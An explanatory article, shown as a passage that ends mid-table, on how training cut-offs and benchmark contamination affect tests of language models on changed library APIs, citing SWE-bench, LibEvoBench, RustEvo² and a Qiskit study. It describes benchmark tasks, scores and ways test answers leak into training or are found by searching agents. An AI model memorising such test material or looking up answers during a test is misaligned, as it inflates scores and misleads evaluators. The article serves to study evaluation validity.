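# Training cut-offs and contamination in testing language models on newly released software

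## What are training cut-offs and contamination?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, from patterns it has learned in a very large body of existing text, called its training data. The training cut-off is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contain little or no text. Programmers continue to rename functions, fix bugs and publish new packages after that date, so the training data contain little or no information about those changes.

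Contamination, a separate problem, occurs when the answers to a test are in the model's training data or within its reach during the test. The score may then overstate what the model can work out for itself. Researchers measure how well models write code by setting tasks with known answers, and many of those tasks come from public websites that developers also use as training material. Testing on software newer than the cut-off seems to avoid contamination, because the model can't have been trained on it, but the model may do badly simply because it lacks facts about the software.

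### Libraries, versions and deprecation

Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other people maintain, such as PyTorch, a widely used library for machine learning. Programs use a library through its API (application programming interface), which consists of functions (named operations), classes (templates for objects), and the parameters that a programmer fills in.

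PyTorch has a function that solves least-squares problems. Given a matrix of measurements A and a matrix of outcomes B, it finds the X for which AX is as close as possible to B. The simplest case is fitting a straight line through scattered points. The function began as `torch.gels`. The developers renamed it `torch.lstsq` in version 1.2, which PyTorch's *New Releases* (2019) dates to 8 August 2019. PyTorch's change record, *Rename gels to lstsq*, shows that they kept the old name working but attached a warning to it. This is called deprecation, and it means that the developers advise against using the old call and intend to remove it. PyTorch 1.3 no longer included `torch.gels`. In version 1.9, released in June 2021, the developers deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this history as its opening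 example.

The second change altered the signature, meaning a function's name together with its parameters, their order and their default values. PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* documentation gives the older signature as `torch.lstsq(input, A, *, out=None)`, where `input` stands for the matrix B. The newer one, in PyTorch's *torch.linalg.lstsq* documentation, is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B, rcond=None, *, driver=None)`. The two matrices have changed places, and there is a new setting, `rcond`, which takes the value `None` if the programmer leaves it out. (Wang and colleagues describe the move as one that left the parameters alone. The documentation contradicts them.) The result also comes back in a different form, so a programmer has to replace the whole line:

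- old: `X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]`
- new: `X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`

A model whose training data end in 2020 will probably write the old line for a least-squares fit, because that was the current form in the code it learned from. The line is correct in PyTorch versions 1.2 to 1.8, and it runs with a warning in versions 1.9 to 1.12. PyTorch's developers removed the function in version 1.13, and in the version 2.6 source file *_linalg_utils.py*, the old name only raises an error. Writing the old line for version 2.6 is a version error, meaning a call that is valid in some other version of a library but wrong for the version requested.

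Partial knowledge can do more damage. A model that knows the new function name but only the old argument order would write `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`. Because A and B have the same number of rows, that call can run without an error and return the solution to a different problem.

### Stored knowledge and supplied material

During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next fragment more probable. Stored knowledge is what the model can then produce from those weights without documents or tools. Training does not reliably mark code as current or obsolete. Wang and colleagues searched public code for 145 deprecated calls and their replacements in eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 functions that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement,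 so a model trained on such code learns both forms.

An announced cut-off is therefore a poor guide to a model's knowledge of a particular library. The effective cut-off is the date up to which testing shows that a model has real knowledge of a given source or library.

A model can also use information it receives after training. A user can paste the documentation into the prompt. An agent, which is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web search, can look up the documentation itself, or run its code and read the output. The removed `torch.lstsq` is an easy case for an agent, since the error message contains the correct replacement line. None of this changes the model's weights, so if it gets the same request without the documentation or the tools, it may produce the old call again.

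### Completing a call and repairing a repository

Research on this subject repeatedly uses two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model completes an API call. Wang and colleagues took the functions they had found, cut each one off just before the line with the deprecated or replacement call, and had seven models write the next line. They then checked whether that line used the deprecated call, its replacement or something else.

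The surrounding code strongly affected which call the models chose. Among completions that used either call, the models chose the deprecated one in 70 to 90 per cent of cases where the original function had used it, and in 9 to 18 per cent where the original function had used the replacement. The newest of those models dates from early 2024, so the figures are out of date, but they show that a model can have both forms available and still produce the wrong one. The test compares names and does not run the code, so it cannot assess the 77 to 91 per cent of completions that used neither call, some of which may have been good solutions.

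In the other kind of test, the model has to repair a real project. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers keep repositories, which hold a project's code and the history of its changes. Users report faults or request features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with proposed code changes called pull requests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

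For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests or the reference fix (often called the gold patch), which is the change a human wrote to solve the original issue. After the model edits the code, the testers run two groups of hidden tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second group passed both times and is used to check that the model's change hasn't broken anything else. The change has to pass both groups, but it doesn't have to resemble the reference fix. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that the function now returns that expression correctly.

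Some hidden tests were less fair. One task concerned a setting that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored. The issue only described this problem, but to pass the test, the model's code had to give a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and that the company discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

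These 500 issues are a narrow sample of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and that half date from 2020 or earlier. About 90 per cent would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

Tests that run the code usually report pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard estimate. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, then

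pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The testers average this over all tasks. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A model that succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts at a task has a pass@1 of 40 per cent on it and a pass@5 of about 98 per cent, so scores are comparable only if k is the same.

### How answers reach a model

A model can reach a correct answer by inference, working it out from the task, the code and general skill, or by recall, remembering an answer it has seen. A passing test does not show which of these the model used. Contamination is the exposure of a model to a test's questions or answers before or during the test, and it makes recall or simple copying possible.

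The first route to contamination is through training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company stopped reporting scores on that test, compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. A test's files can be copied directly into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that test material can also enter through blog posts, written-up solutions, and question-and-answer collections used in later stages of training, or be included deliberately by people who want a higher ranking. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues and their fixes were public before anyone made them into a test.

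The second route is test-time leakage, which is an agent's access, while being tested, to material that contains the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes degrees of it, from search results that reveal only the name of the test to pages that give both the question and its answer. In a repair task, the answer may also be in the later history of the repository the agent is working on. As a precaution, the research organisation Epoch AI gives the model a command line and editing tools but no network access, and deletes all project history after the original issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

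The training cut-off has no bearing on this second route. An agent with a web browser can find a fix published yesterday.

### Exposure, memorisation and familiarity

Exposure means only that the material was in the training data or within reach. The model may still be unable to reproduce it, and the score may not have risen. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this for code in four situations: the training data contained only the question, only the answer, both but in different places, or both together as a pair. For LLaMA and StarCoder, two large models with published training data, they compared scores on items from that data with scores on slightly altered versions that the models had not been trained on. Only the paired items raised scores, by 5.62 to 21.82 per cent when the task was to write code.

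Both models are old, and the scores measured similarity to the reference answer rather than whether the code worked, so the effect sizes may not carry over to SWE-bench. The distinction still matters there because a pull request often shows a bug's description and its fix on the same page.

Verbatim memorisation is a stronger condition, in which the model can reproduce a text word for word. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text in the training data and the length of the prompt. A model may also benefit from exposure to a text it cannot reproduce. OpenAI compares this to students who have seen an exam in advance, who may not have memorised the answers but will still do better than the rest.

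A model can also be familiar with a project without having seen the fix for a given issue. Django's code, manuals and discussions are widely available on the public web, and a model trained on them will have learned how the project arranges its files and names its functions. This is a legitimate advantage, and human contributors to Django have it too. But as Brand and Denain point out, most engineers work on private code that models have not seen, and a score that depends on familiarity is a poor predictor of performance on that code.

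In practice, it is hard to distinguish data a model was trained on from data that is only similar. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a detector that gives scores near 100 per cent for data used in training. It also gives scores as high as 60 per cent for some collections that resembled the training data but were not in it.

### Why test on new software?

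Jimenez and colleagues' collection method works on almost any Python project on GitHub, so testers can keep adding issues created after a model's training date. The researchers believe this ensures that the solutions were not in the model's training data. *TRACER* (2026) describes a family of tests that collect new tasks in this way so that the tasks are more recent than models' training cut-offs.

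Other ways to check for memorisation can be inconclusive. *The Recall Trap* (2026) studied how the choice of code shown to a model affects its repairs on SWE-bench Verified. To test whether memorisation explained the results, the researchers compared more and less popular projects, assuming that models memorise popular ones better. They found almost no relation between popularity and the effect. But every project in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so the comparison could not rule out exposure common to all of them. The paper calls a test dated after the cut-off "the decisive control" and leaves it for later work.

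Testing a model on software released after its training cut-off removes most opportunities for it to recall the fix, provided that the cut-off is accurate and the agent cannot look the answer up. A time split compares scores on tasks dated before and after the cut-off. A lower score on the later tasks could mean that the model had been recalling memorised answers to the earlier ones, but it could equally mean that the later tasks depend on functions the model has no stored knowledge of. This lack of knowledge affects repair tasks less than call completion, because the repository contains much of the code the model needs, though a fix may still rely on another library that has changed.

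Suppose that a test asks for a least-squares fit in PyTorch 1.13, without providing documentation or letting the model run its code. The model with the 2020 cut-off recognises the problem, sets up both matrices correctly and calls `torch.lstsq`. The program stops with an error, and pass@1 records the same failure as it would for a model that could not recognise a least-squares problem. One line of documentation might have been enough for the first model to succeed, while the second would have needed much more help.

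## How precisely can a model's cut-off be known?

Real training data rarely end at a single date, as the least-squares example assumed they did in 2020. Developers assemble them from many collections with different end dates, and a large part usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied in batches called dumps. A dump made in 2023 also contains pages that have not changed since 2019, so the newest date may apply to only a small part of the data.

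Text about a software release also takes years to build up. When PyTorch 1.9 came out in June 2021, few tutorials or projects can have used its replacement for `torch.lstsq`. Cut-offs of July 2021 and July 2024 both fall after that release, but a model with the later cut-off had far more examples to learn from. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) give this slow build-up as the reason scores on *LibEvoBench*, their test of version-specific knowledge, fall on newer releases, including some that came out before the cut-off.

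Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses bulk text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, feedback and practice tasks, which can be newer than anything in the bulk text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which describes the model's training and testing, gives an end date of May 2025 for the public web data. It gives none for the licensed, user-contributed and company-generated data, or for post-training.

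### What developers publish

Anthropic gives many of its models both a training data cut-off and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which users can expect the model's knowledge to be dependable. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lists August 2025 for training data and May 2025 for reliable knowledge. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both.

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a single date, June 2026, for the current Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both the reliable-knowledge and training-data cut-offs. But the hub's training-data entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe the data without dating it (Anthropic, 2026). A similar Anthropic table labels the single date only "Knowledge cutoff". It is probably the reliable-knowledge cut-off, since that is the one the company's comparison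 table shows for Opus 4.5. If so, the training data may run past June 2026.

Cipollone and colleagues list published cut-off dates of August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. Google gives a cut-off date on each model's page, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), and the comparison site Llamaha lists January 2025 for the Gemini 3 family. These models all predate the current GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and a new model's cut-off can't be inferred from its predecessor's.

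Developers of open-weight models often publish no cut-off date. Alibaba gives none for Qwen3.5, so Cipollone and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison by date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found no official date for the DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai models they tested, or for Amazon's closed Nova models. They also found that AI21 had given two dates for Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 in one place and 22 August 2024 in another.

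### Conflicting dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6

Two studies from 2026 give different cut-offs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cipollone and colleagues list August 2025, and Rasyidi and Faiz list April 2025 in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*.

Anthropic gives August 2025 as the reliable-knowledge date for Sonnet 4.6. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* and Llamaha, both citing Anthropic, give January 2026 as the end of its training data. Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, uses the phrase "trained on data up until" for every model, but the date it gives is the training data cut-off for Opus 4.5 and the reliable-knowledge date for Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 4.6 system card gives May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with either of the model's other dates unless the data from later months came from other material.

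It is less clear where the April 2025 date came from. Rasyidi and Faiz state that they used official sources where available, but the only Anthropic document in their references is the system card for Claude 4, an earlier generation. They also give April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's help page lists January 2026. A third-party catalogue page, pickmodel's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, also gives April 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, but it lists the model's release date as July 2025, about half a year too early. Rasyidi and Faiz may have relied on a similar list, but nothing in their study confirms this.

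The choice of cut-off date can decide whether a test is valid. Suppose a tester gives Sonnet 4.6 bugs that programmers reported and fixed between May and December 2025. If the tester uses a cut-off of April 2025, all eight months of tasks look safe from contamination, but only the last four do with a cut-off of August 2025, and none do with January 2026.

Rasyidi and Faiz tested 17 models on Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers, and used their cut-off dates to group them by whether they fell after the releases of version 1.3 (November 2024) and version 2.0 (31 March 2025). Sonnet 4.6 belongs in the most recent group whether its cut-off is April 2025 or January 2026, but the earlier date leaves only a month for text about version 2.0 to appear, compared with ten months for the later one.

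Rasyidi and Faiz probably put another model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, in the wrong group. They mark its cut-off as unknown and place it among models that probably had data on version 1.3, but Pęzik and colleagues had already found an official cut-off of July 2024, before the release of either version 1.3 or version 2.0. GPT-OSS-120B's pass@1 was 35 per cent on version 1.3 and 43 per cent on version 2.0, while the best of the three models they list as predating both versions reached 19 and 29 per cent. Moving GPT-OSS-120B into that group would weaken the link Rasyidi and Faiz report between a recent cut-off and a good score.

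### Measuring an effective cut-off from probabilities

Researchers can also measure what a model knows, without relying on the developer's date. Given an existing document, a tester can take the probability that the model assigned to each token, or fragment of text, and combine these probabilities into a single number, the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, and if every token had a probability of one half, it would be 2. Text that closely matches the training data tends to have a low perplexity.

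Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity to find which dated version of a source a model fits best. They called the date of that version the effective cut-off. For Wikipedia, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
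3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages P so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, using (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). This makes it possible to compare the curves of different models.
5. Take the month with the value 0 as the effective cut-off. The low point is often broad, so the researchers advise reading the result as a range of dates.

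The method worked for three groups of models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia from around that month. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a March 2023 copy, but their perplexity was lowest on the 2019 versions. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around January 2020.

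To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training data, searched them for copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. Recent web dumps contained many old copies, some on other websites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but two copies of an article from different years can differ so much that both stay in the data. In RedPajama's case, the old versions seem to have outweighed the single new one.

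A model with an effective cut-off of 2019 may therefore have seen later text. RedPajama's training data did contain the 2023 text. The effective cut-off helps predict which version of a source a model will reproduce, but a tester who treated it as the end of the model's exposure would accept contaminated tasks as clean.

For a software library, the same steps would use the version of the manual from each release. However, the method needs the model's token probabilities, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that this restricts it to open models.

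### Quizzing a model or asking it

Pęzik and colleagues' method needs only a model's answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. They kept about seven questions for each week. Each tested model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers on a sample of 500 questions.

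An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average mark changed abruptly. It divides the series of marks into segments to minimise the total variation within them plus a penalty for each break. It therefore adds a break only where the fit improves by more than the penalty, and it can find several breaks in one model's marks.

The researchers compared the results with the developers' dates and with the models' own answers about their cut-offs:

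| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks found by the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
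| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | October 2023 | July 2024 |

Asking the model is the worst of these methods. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years earlier than OpenAI's. In a forum post titled *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cut-off as June 2024, a year and a half before the date that Cipollone and colleagues list. The user suspects OpenAI of secretly substituting an older model, but wrong answers of this kind are too common to support that suspicion. A model has no record of when its developer collected the data, and it may repeat a date from text about earlier models or one that it learned in post-training.

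The quiz is more informative, but breaks in a model's scores need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early break may mark the end of an initial training stage, with a smaller amount of newer text added later. But in their own results, at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a break between 19 and 26 February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the news text available to all developers, would better explain the coincidence.

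Refusals also make a cut-off harder to estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99 per cent of the questions from after June 2024, although Google gives its cut-off as January 2025. It may have lacked the facts, or it may have learned in post-training to decline questions about recent events. GPT-OSS-120B more clearly lacked the knowledge, since it declined only 32 per cent of the questions after its break and its average mark still fell from 0.72 to 0.19.

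A tester could build the same kind of quiz for a library, with questions about functions that appeared or changed in dated releases. It would measure the knowledge that matters for the test, and the tester could check every answer against the library's documentation. But little code uses a new release at first, so scores would probably fall gradually rather than abruptly, and the result would again be a range of dates.

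### Choosing a date for a test

To rule out recall, a tester needs a date after which nothing can have entered the training data. The reliable-knowledge date is unsuitable because the training data may include later material. The training data cut-off is better, though it may not cover every stage of training. Some testers might add a margin of a few months, but the right length is hard to know. For Sonnet 4.6, a three-month margin after the reliable-knowledge date of August 2025 would end in November, two months before the training data end.

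The model's release date is safer to rely on than its cut-off, because nobody can train a model on text that appeared after its weights were public. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers, where the company can change the model later. A tester can reduce that risk by choosing a fixed version, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and using only tasks newer than that version.

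Dating the task needs the same care as dating the cut-off. The relevant date is when the fix or function first became public. Open-source projects usually develop new functions in public, so the code may be on GitHub months before the release that includes it.

Using the release date means discarding usable tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, it means losing the two months of tasks since the end of June. For GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025 with a stated cut-off of July 2024, it means losing about a year of tasks. A fair comparison of several models has to start from the latest release date among them, which leaves even fewer tasks.

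Small test sets give imprecise scores. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half the tasks, the margin is about 4 percentage points with 500 tasks. With 50 tasks it is about 14 points, which is enough to hide most differences between leading models.

A study of missing knowledge, such as the one by Rasyidi and Faiz, also has to identify releases that a model had a fair chance to learn. The cautious choice is a release from well before the model's reliable-knowledge cut-off, so that code and discussion had time to accumulate. Releases later than that but before the model's own release date should be left out of both the known and unknown groups. Researchers can use a short quiz on the library to check that the model did learn it.

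## How do models handle APIs that changed after their cut-off?

Language models do much worse on APIs that changed after their cut-off than on APIs that changed before it. In one early study, giving models documentation widened this gap, which suggests that missing facts are not the only cause. Models also fail on library versions from well before their cut-off, though in at least one study the scoring method probably accounts for some of the failures.

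### Scores before and after the cut-off

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, tested models on Rust, a programming language whose developers publish a new version about every six weeks. They collected 588 API changes from versions 1.71 to 1.84, 380 of them in Rust's own libraries and 208 in 15 popular packages from other programmers. They sorted the changes into four kinds:

- stabilisations (31.3 per cent), in which a function leaves its experimental stage and becomes officially supported
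- signature changes (31.5 per cent), which alter a function's parameters or the type of result it returns
- behavioural changes (33.2 per cent), in which a function works differently but keeps its signature
- deprecations (4.1 per cent)

The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a programming task, a solution and a test program for each API change. Each task describes a problem without naming the API that solves it. Each test program checks that the submitted code calls the intended API and gives the right results.

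To measure the effect of the cut-off, the researchers compared 204 tasks on changes from July to October 2023 with 220 tasks on changes from September 2024 to January 2025. The five models in this comparison had cut-offs between October 2023 and July 2024, so the early changes came before every cut-off (only just, for OpenAI's o1-mini) and the late ones came after. Each model attempted the tasks with and without documentation for the API. All five models are now old and their scores are history, but the pattern in the averages is still worth working through:

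| Average pass@1 (per cent) | Changes before the cut-off | Changes after the cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documentation | 56.1 | 32.5 | 23.6 |
| With documentation | 70.9 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Gain from documentation | 14.8 | 8.9 | |

Documentation removed about a third of the failures on the earlier changes (14.8 of 43.9 points) but only about an eighth on the later ones (8.9 of 67.5). If the models had failed on the later changes only because they lacked the facts, documentation would have helped most there, so missing facts alone cannot explain why they failed more often on those changes.

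Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of documentation for APIs they saw in training. This is plausible, since a model that has seen a function in use needs the documentation only for details. But the early and late sets contain different tasks, and the late ones may be harder, possibly because they have a different mix of API changes. With documentation, ten models averaged 65.8 per cent on stabilisations, 58.2 on signature changes, 40.4 on deprecations and 38.0 on behavioural changes. Even if the early set had contained only stabilisations and the late set only behavioural changes, these averages would produce a gap of 27.8 points, slightly less than the 29.5 observed. The mix is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the tasks could differ in other ways.

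A smaller comparison has the same weakness. The researchers wrote 50 tasks on Rust functions that had not changed since before version 1.70 and 50 on functions that had. When given documentation for both, the ten models averaged 72.2 per cent on the unchanged functions and 54.6 per cent on the changed ones.

In practice, a program often has to find the right documentation first. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This raised the average score of five models on the later changes from 34.9 to 48.4 per cent. Liang and colleagues compare this with 57.7 per cent for models that received the right documentation directly, and conclude that retrieval achieves about 60 per cent of the possible gain. However, the 57.7 per cent is those models' average on all 588 tasks, including the ones from before the cut-off. On the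 later changes alone, retrieval worked about as well as direct documentation for DeepSeek-V3 (46.5 per cent with retrieval and 46.4 with direct documentation) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (42.9 and 42.7).

### Stable and changing functions

Cipollone and colleagues partly avoided the problem of unequal tasks by comparing two groups of functions within each release. *LibEvoBench* covers 29 versions of PyTorch and of the numerical and scientific Python libraries NumPy and SciPy. The researchers traced every public function through these versions, calling it stable if its signature was the same in all of them and evolving if the developers had added, removed or altered it.

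Thirteen models then answered about 124,000 questions, without tools or extra time to reason. Some questions showed real code from a project that specified its library version, with one call removed for the model to fill in. Others described a function and required its name, or gave a function's name and the library version and required the full signature.

GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 per cent on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4, and the smallest of three Qwen3.5 models averaged 63.3 and 54.7. Scores on stable functions stayed roughly level from the oldest release to the newest, while scores on evolving functions fell. The larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher than the smallest on every release, but their scores fell at almost the same rate. Extended reasoning did not remove the decline either. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and evolving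 functions grew from 7.5 points on the oldest release to 24.8 on the newest, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with extended reasoning.

For the missing calls, the researchers also varied how much the prompt contained:

- L0: the code, with a gap where the call belongs
- L1: the same code and a short description of the missing function, with its name removed
- L2: the code, the description and the library version
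- L3: the function's name and the version, so that the model has only to supply the parameters

Adding the description raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version barely changed them. On evolving PyTorch functions, adding the version raised GPT-5.1's score by 1.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.6, and lowered Sonnet 4.6's by 0.1. With extended reasoning, adding the version raised their scores by 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively.

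Cipollone and colleagues conclude that documentation helps and that models are largely oblivious to versions. Both findings need some qualification. The "documentation" is the opening summary from the manual, at most 600 characters long, after the researchers had removed the name, the signature and any mention of a version. It makes clear what the missing call should do, but it does not supply the facts that changed. (*NovelAPIBench*, a 2026 test of functions new to each model, gives models much fuller information.)

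There were also few errors that giving the version number could correct. At L2 the score depends only on the function's name, and names from the wrong version made up at most 2.5 per cent of answers for any model and library. Parameters change more often than names, but every prompt that tested parameters included the version, so there is no comparison without it. Models still produced parameters from other versions when the prompt named the right one, which is better evidence that they confuse versions.

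### Is the cut-off responsible for the decline?

In an appendix, Cipollone and colleagues tested whether the cut-off causes the decline on newer releases. They grouped results into ten-month periods by how long before or after a model's published cut-off each library version came out. For models whose cut-offs fell within the range of versions, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across the periods before the cut-off and by a further 8.3 points beyond it. Scores on stable functions showed no such drop. The researchers conclude that the decline comes from the slow build-up of code for each version, not from the cut-off itself.

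There is good evidence that the decline starts before the cut-off. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cut-offs later than every version in the test, yet their scores on evolving functions still drop on the newest releases. A shortage of code that uses those releases is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers inferred it rather than measured it. They had already collected thousands of public projects that specify their library version. Counting the projects for each version would give a rough estimate of how much code existed, and if the explanation is right, scores should track those counts more closely than release dates.

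The cut-off may still matter. Of the 13.1-point drop, 63 per cent comes after it. The researchers argue that if the cut-off were responsible, scores on stable functions would fall too, since those questions come from the same releases. But answering a question about a stable function requires no new facts. If the function's signature has been the same since 2019, a model whose data end in 2023 can answer correctly for a release from 2025. A pure cut-off effect would therefore lower only the scores on evolving functions and leave the stable ones level, which is what the researchers found. The comparison does help to rule out the possibility that questions from newer releases are harder in general.

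The two explanations also overlap, because code stops accumulating in the training data at the cut-off. Scores could fall smoothly from versions well before that date to versions after it. Checking whether the cut-off adds a sudden loss would require comparing the drop per ten-month period on each side, since the total drops of 4.8 and 8.3 points may cover different lengths of time. The evolving functions also differ between releases, and those in the newest releases may be more specialised. The appendix shows only that scores begin to fall before the cut-off and continue to fall after it.

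### Choosing between versions a model has seen

If the cut-off were the main difficulty, models should do well on older versions. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) wrote 328 problems by hand about versions of 26 Python libraries released between 2014 and 2023. They deliberately chose versions from within the training period of most of the models they tested. Each problem concerns a documented change that breaks existing code, and the prompt names the version. Hidden tests then run the answer with that version installed.

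Most of the large commercial models solved 48 to 51 per cent of the tasks, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 55.2 per cent. Like the models in *LibEvoBench*, these are no longer the newest, but their low scores cannot be due to the cut-off. A model that has learned several versions of a library still has to write code for the version given in the prompt.

Some of these failures may be ordinary programming mistakes, and there is no matching set of problems on unchanged functions to compare against. But some do involve versions. For example, when GPT-4o mini was asked for a violin plot (a chart of how values are distributed) in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn, it set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`. That version had deprecated `bw` in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and the answer failed the test.

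Misra and colleagues also gave models documentation through retrieval. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8 to 56.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 59.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the problems remain difficult even with access to the documentation. However, the search returned only about half of the relevant documents, so it must have caused some of the remaining failures.

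Models struggled with almost opposite kinds of change in *GitChameleon 2.0* and *RustEvo²*. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, they solved roughly 55 to 65 per cent of the problems about changed behaviour and 25 to 50 per cent of those about new features. In *RustEvo²*, they did best on newly stabilised functions and worst on changed behaviour. The most likely reason is that the *RustEvo²* figures come from prompts with documentation. A model that relies on stored knowledge can't use a new function unless it has learned that the function exists. Documentation that gives the name and signature makes the function fairly easy to call, but a small change in behaviour is easy to miss in a page about a familiar function. This comparison is only suggestive, because the languages and the definitions of the categories also differ.

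### Why was the middle version of Qiskit hardest?

Rasyidi and Faiz's study of the quantum-computing toolkit Qiskit found a pattern that neither cut-offs nor a shortage of recent code can easily explain. Their test, QUANTUM-API-DRIFT, has 50 tasks. For each task, each of the 17 models wrote three answers for version 0.43 (from April 2023), three for version 1.3 and three for version 2.0. The prompt named the version but included no documentation. The researchers then ran every answer in all three versions, not just the one requested, for a total of 1,350 runs per model.

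All 17 models scored lowest on version 1.3. The scores below are pass@1 percentages in the requested version. The last two columns show how often a model repaired code that worked in the version it was written for but failed in a newer one. For each repair, the model got one attempt and received the failing code, the error message, the task and notes on what had changed.

| Model | Version 0.43 | Version 1.3 | Version 2.0 | Repairs for 1.3 | Repairs for 2.0 |
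|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 43 | 85 | 6 of 51 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 27 | 70 | 1 of 71 | 26 of 26 |
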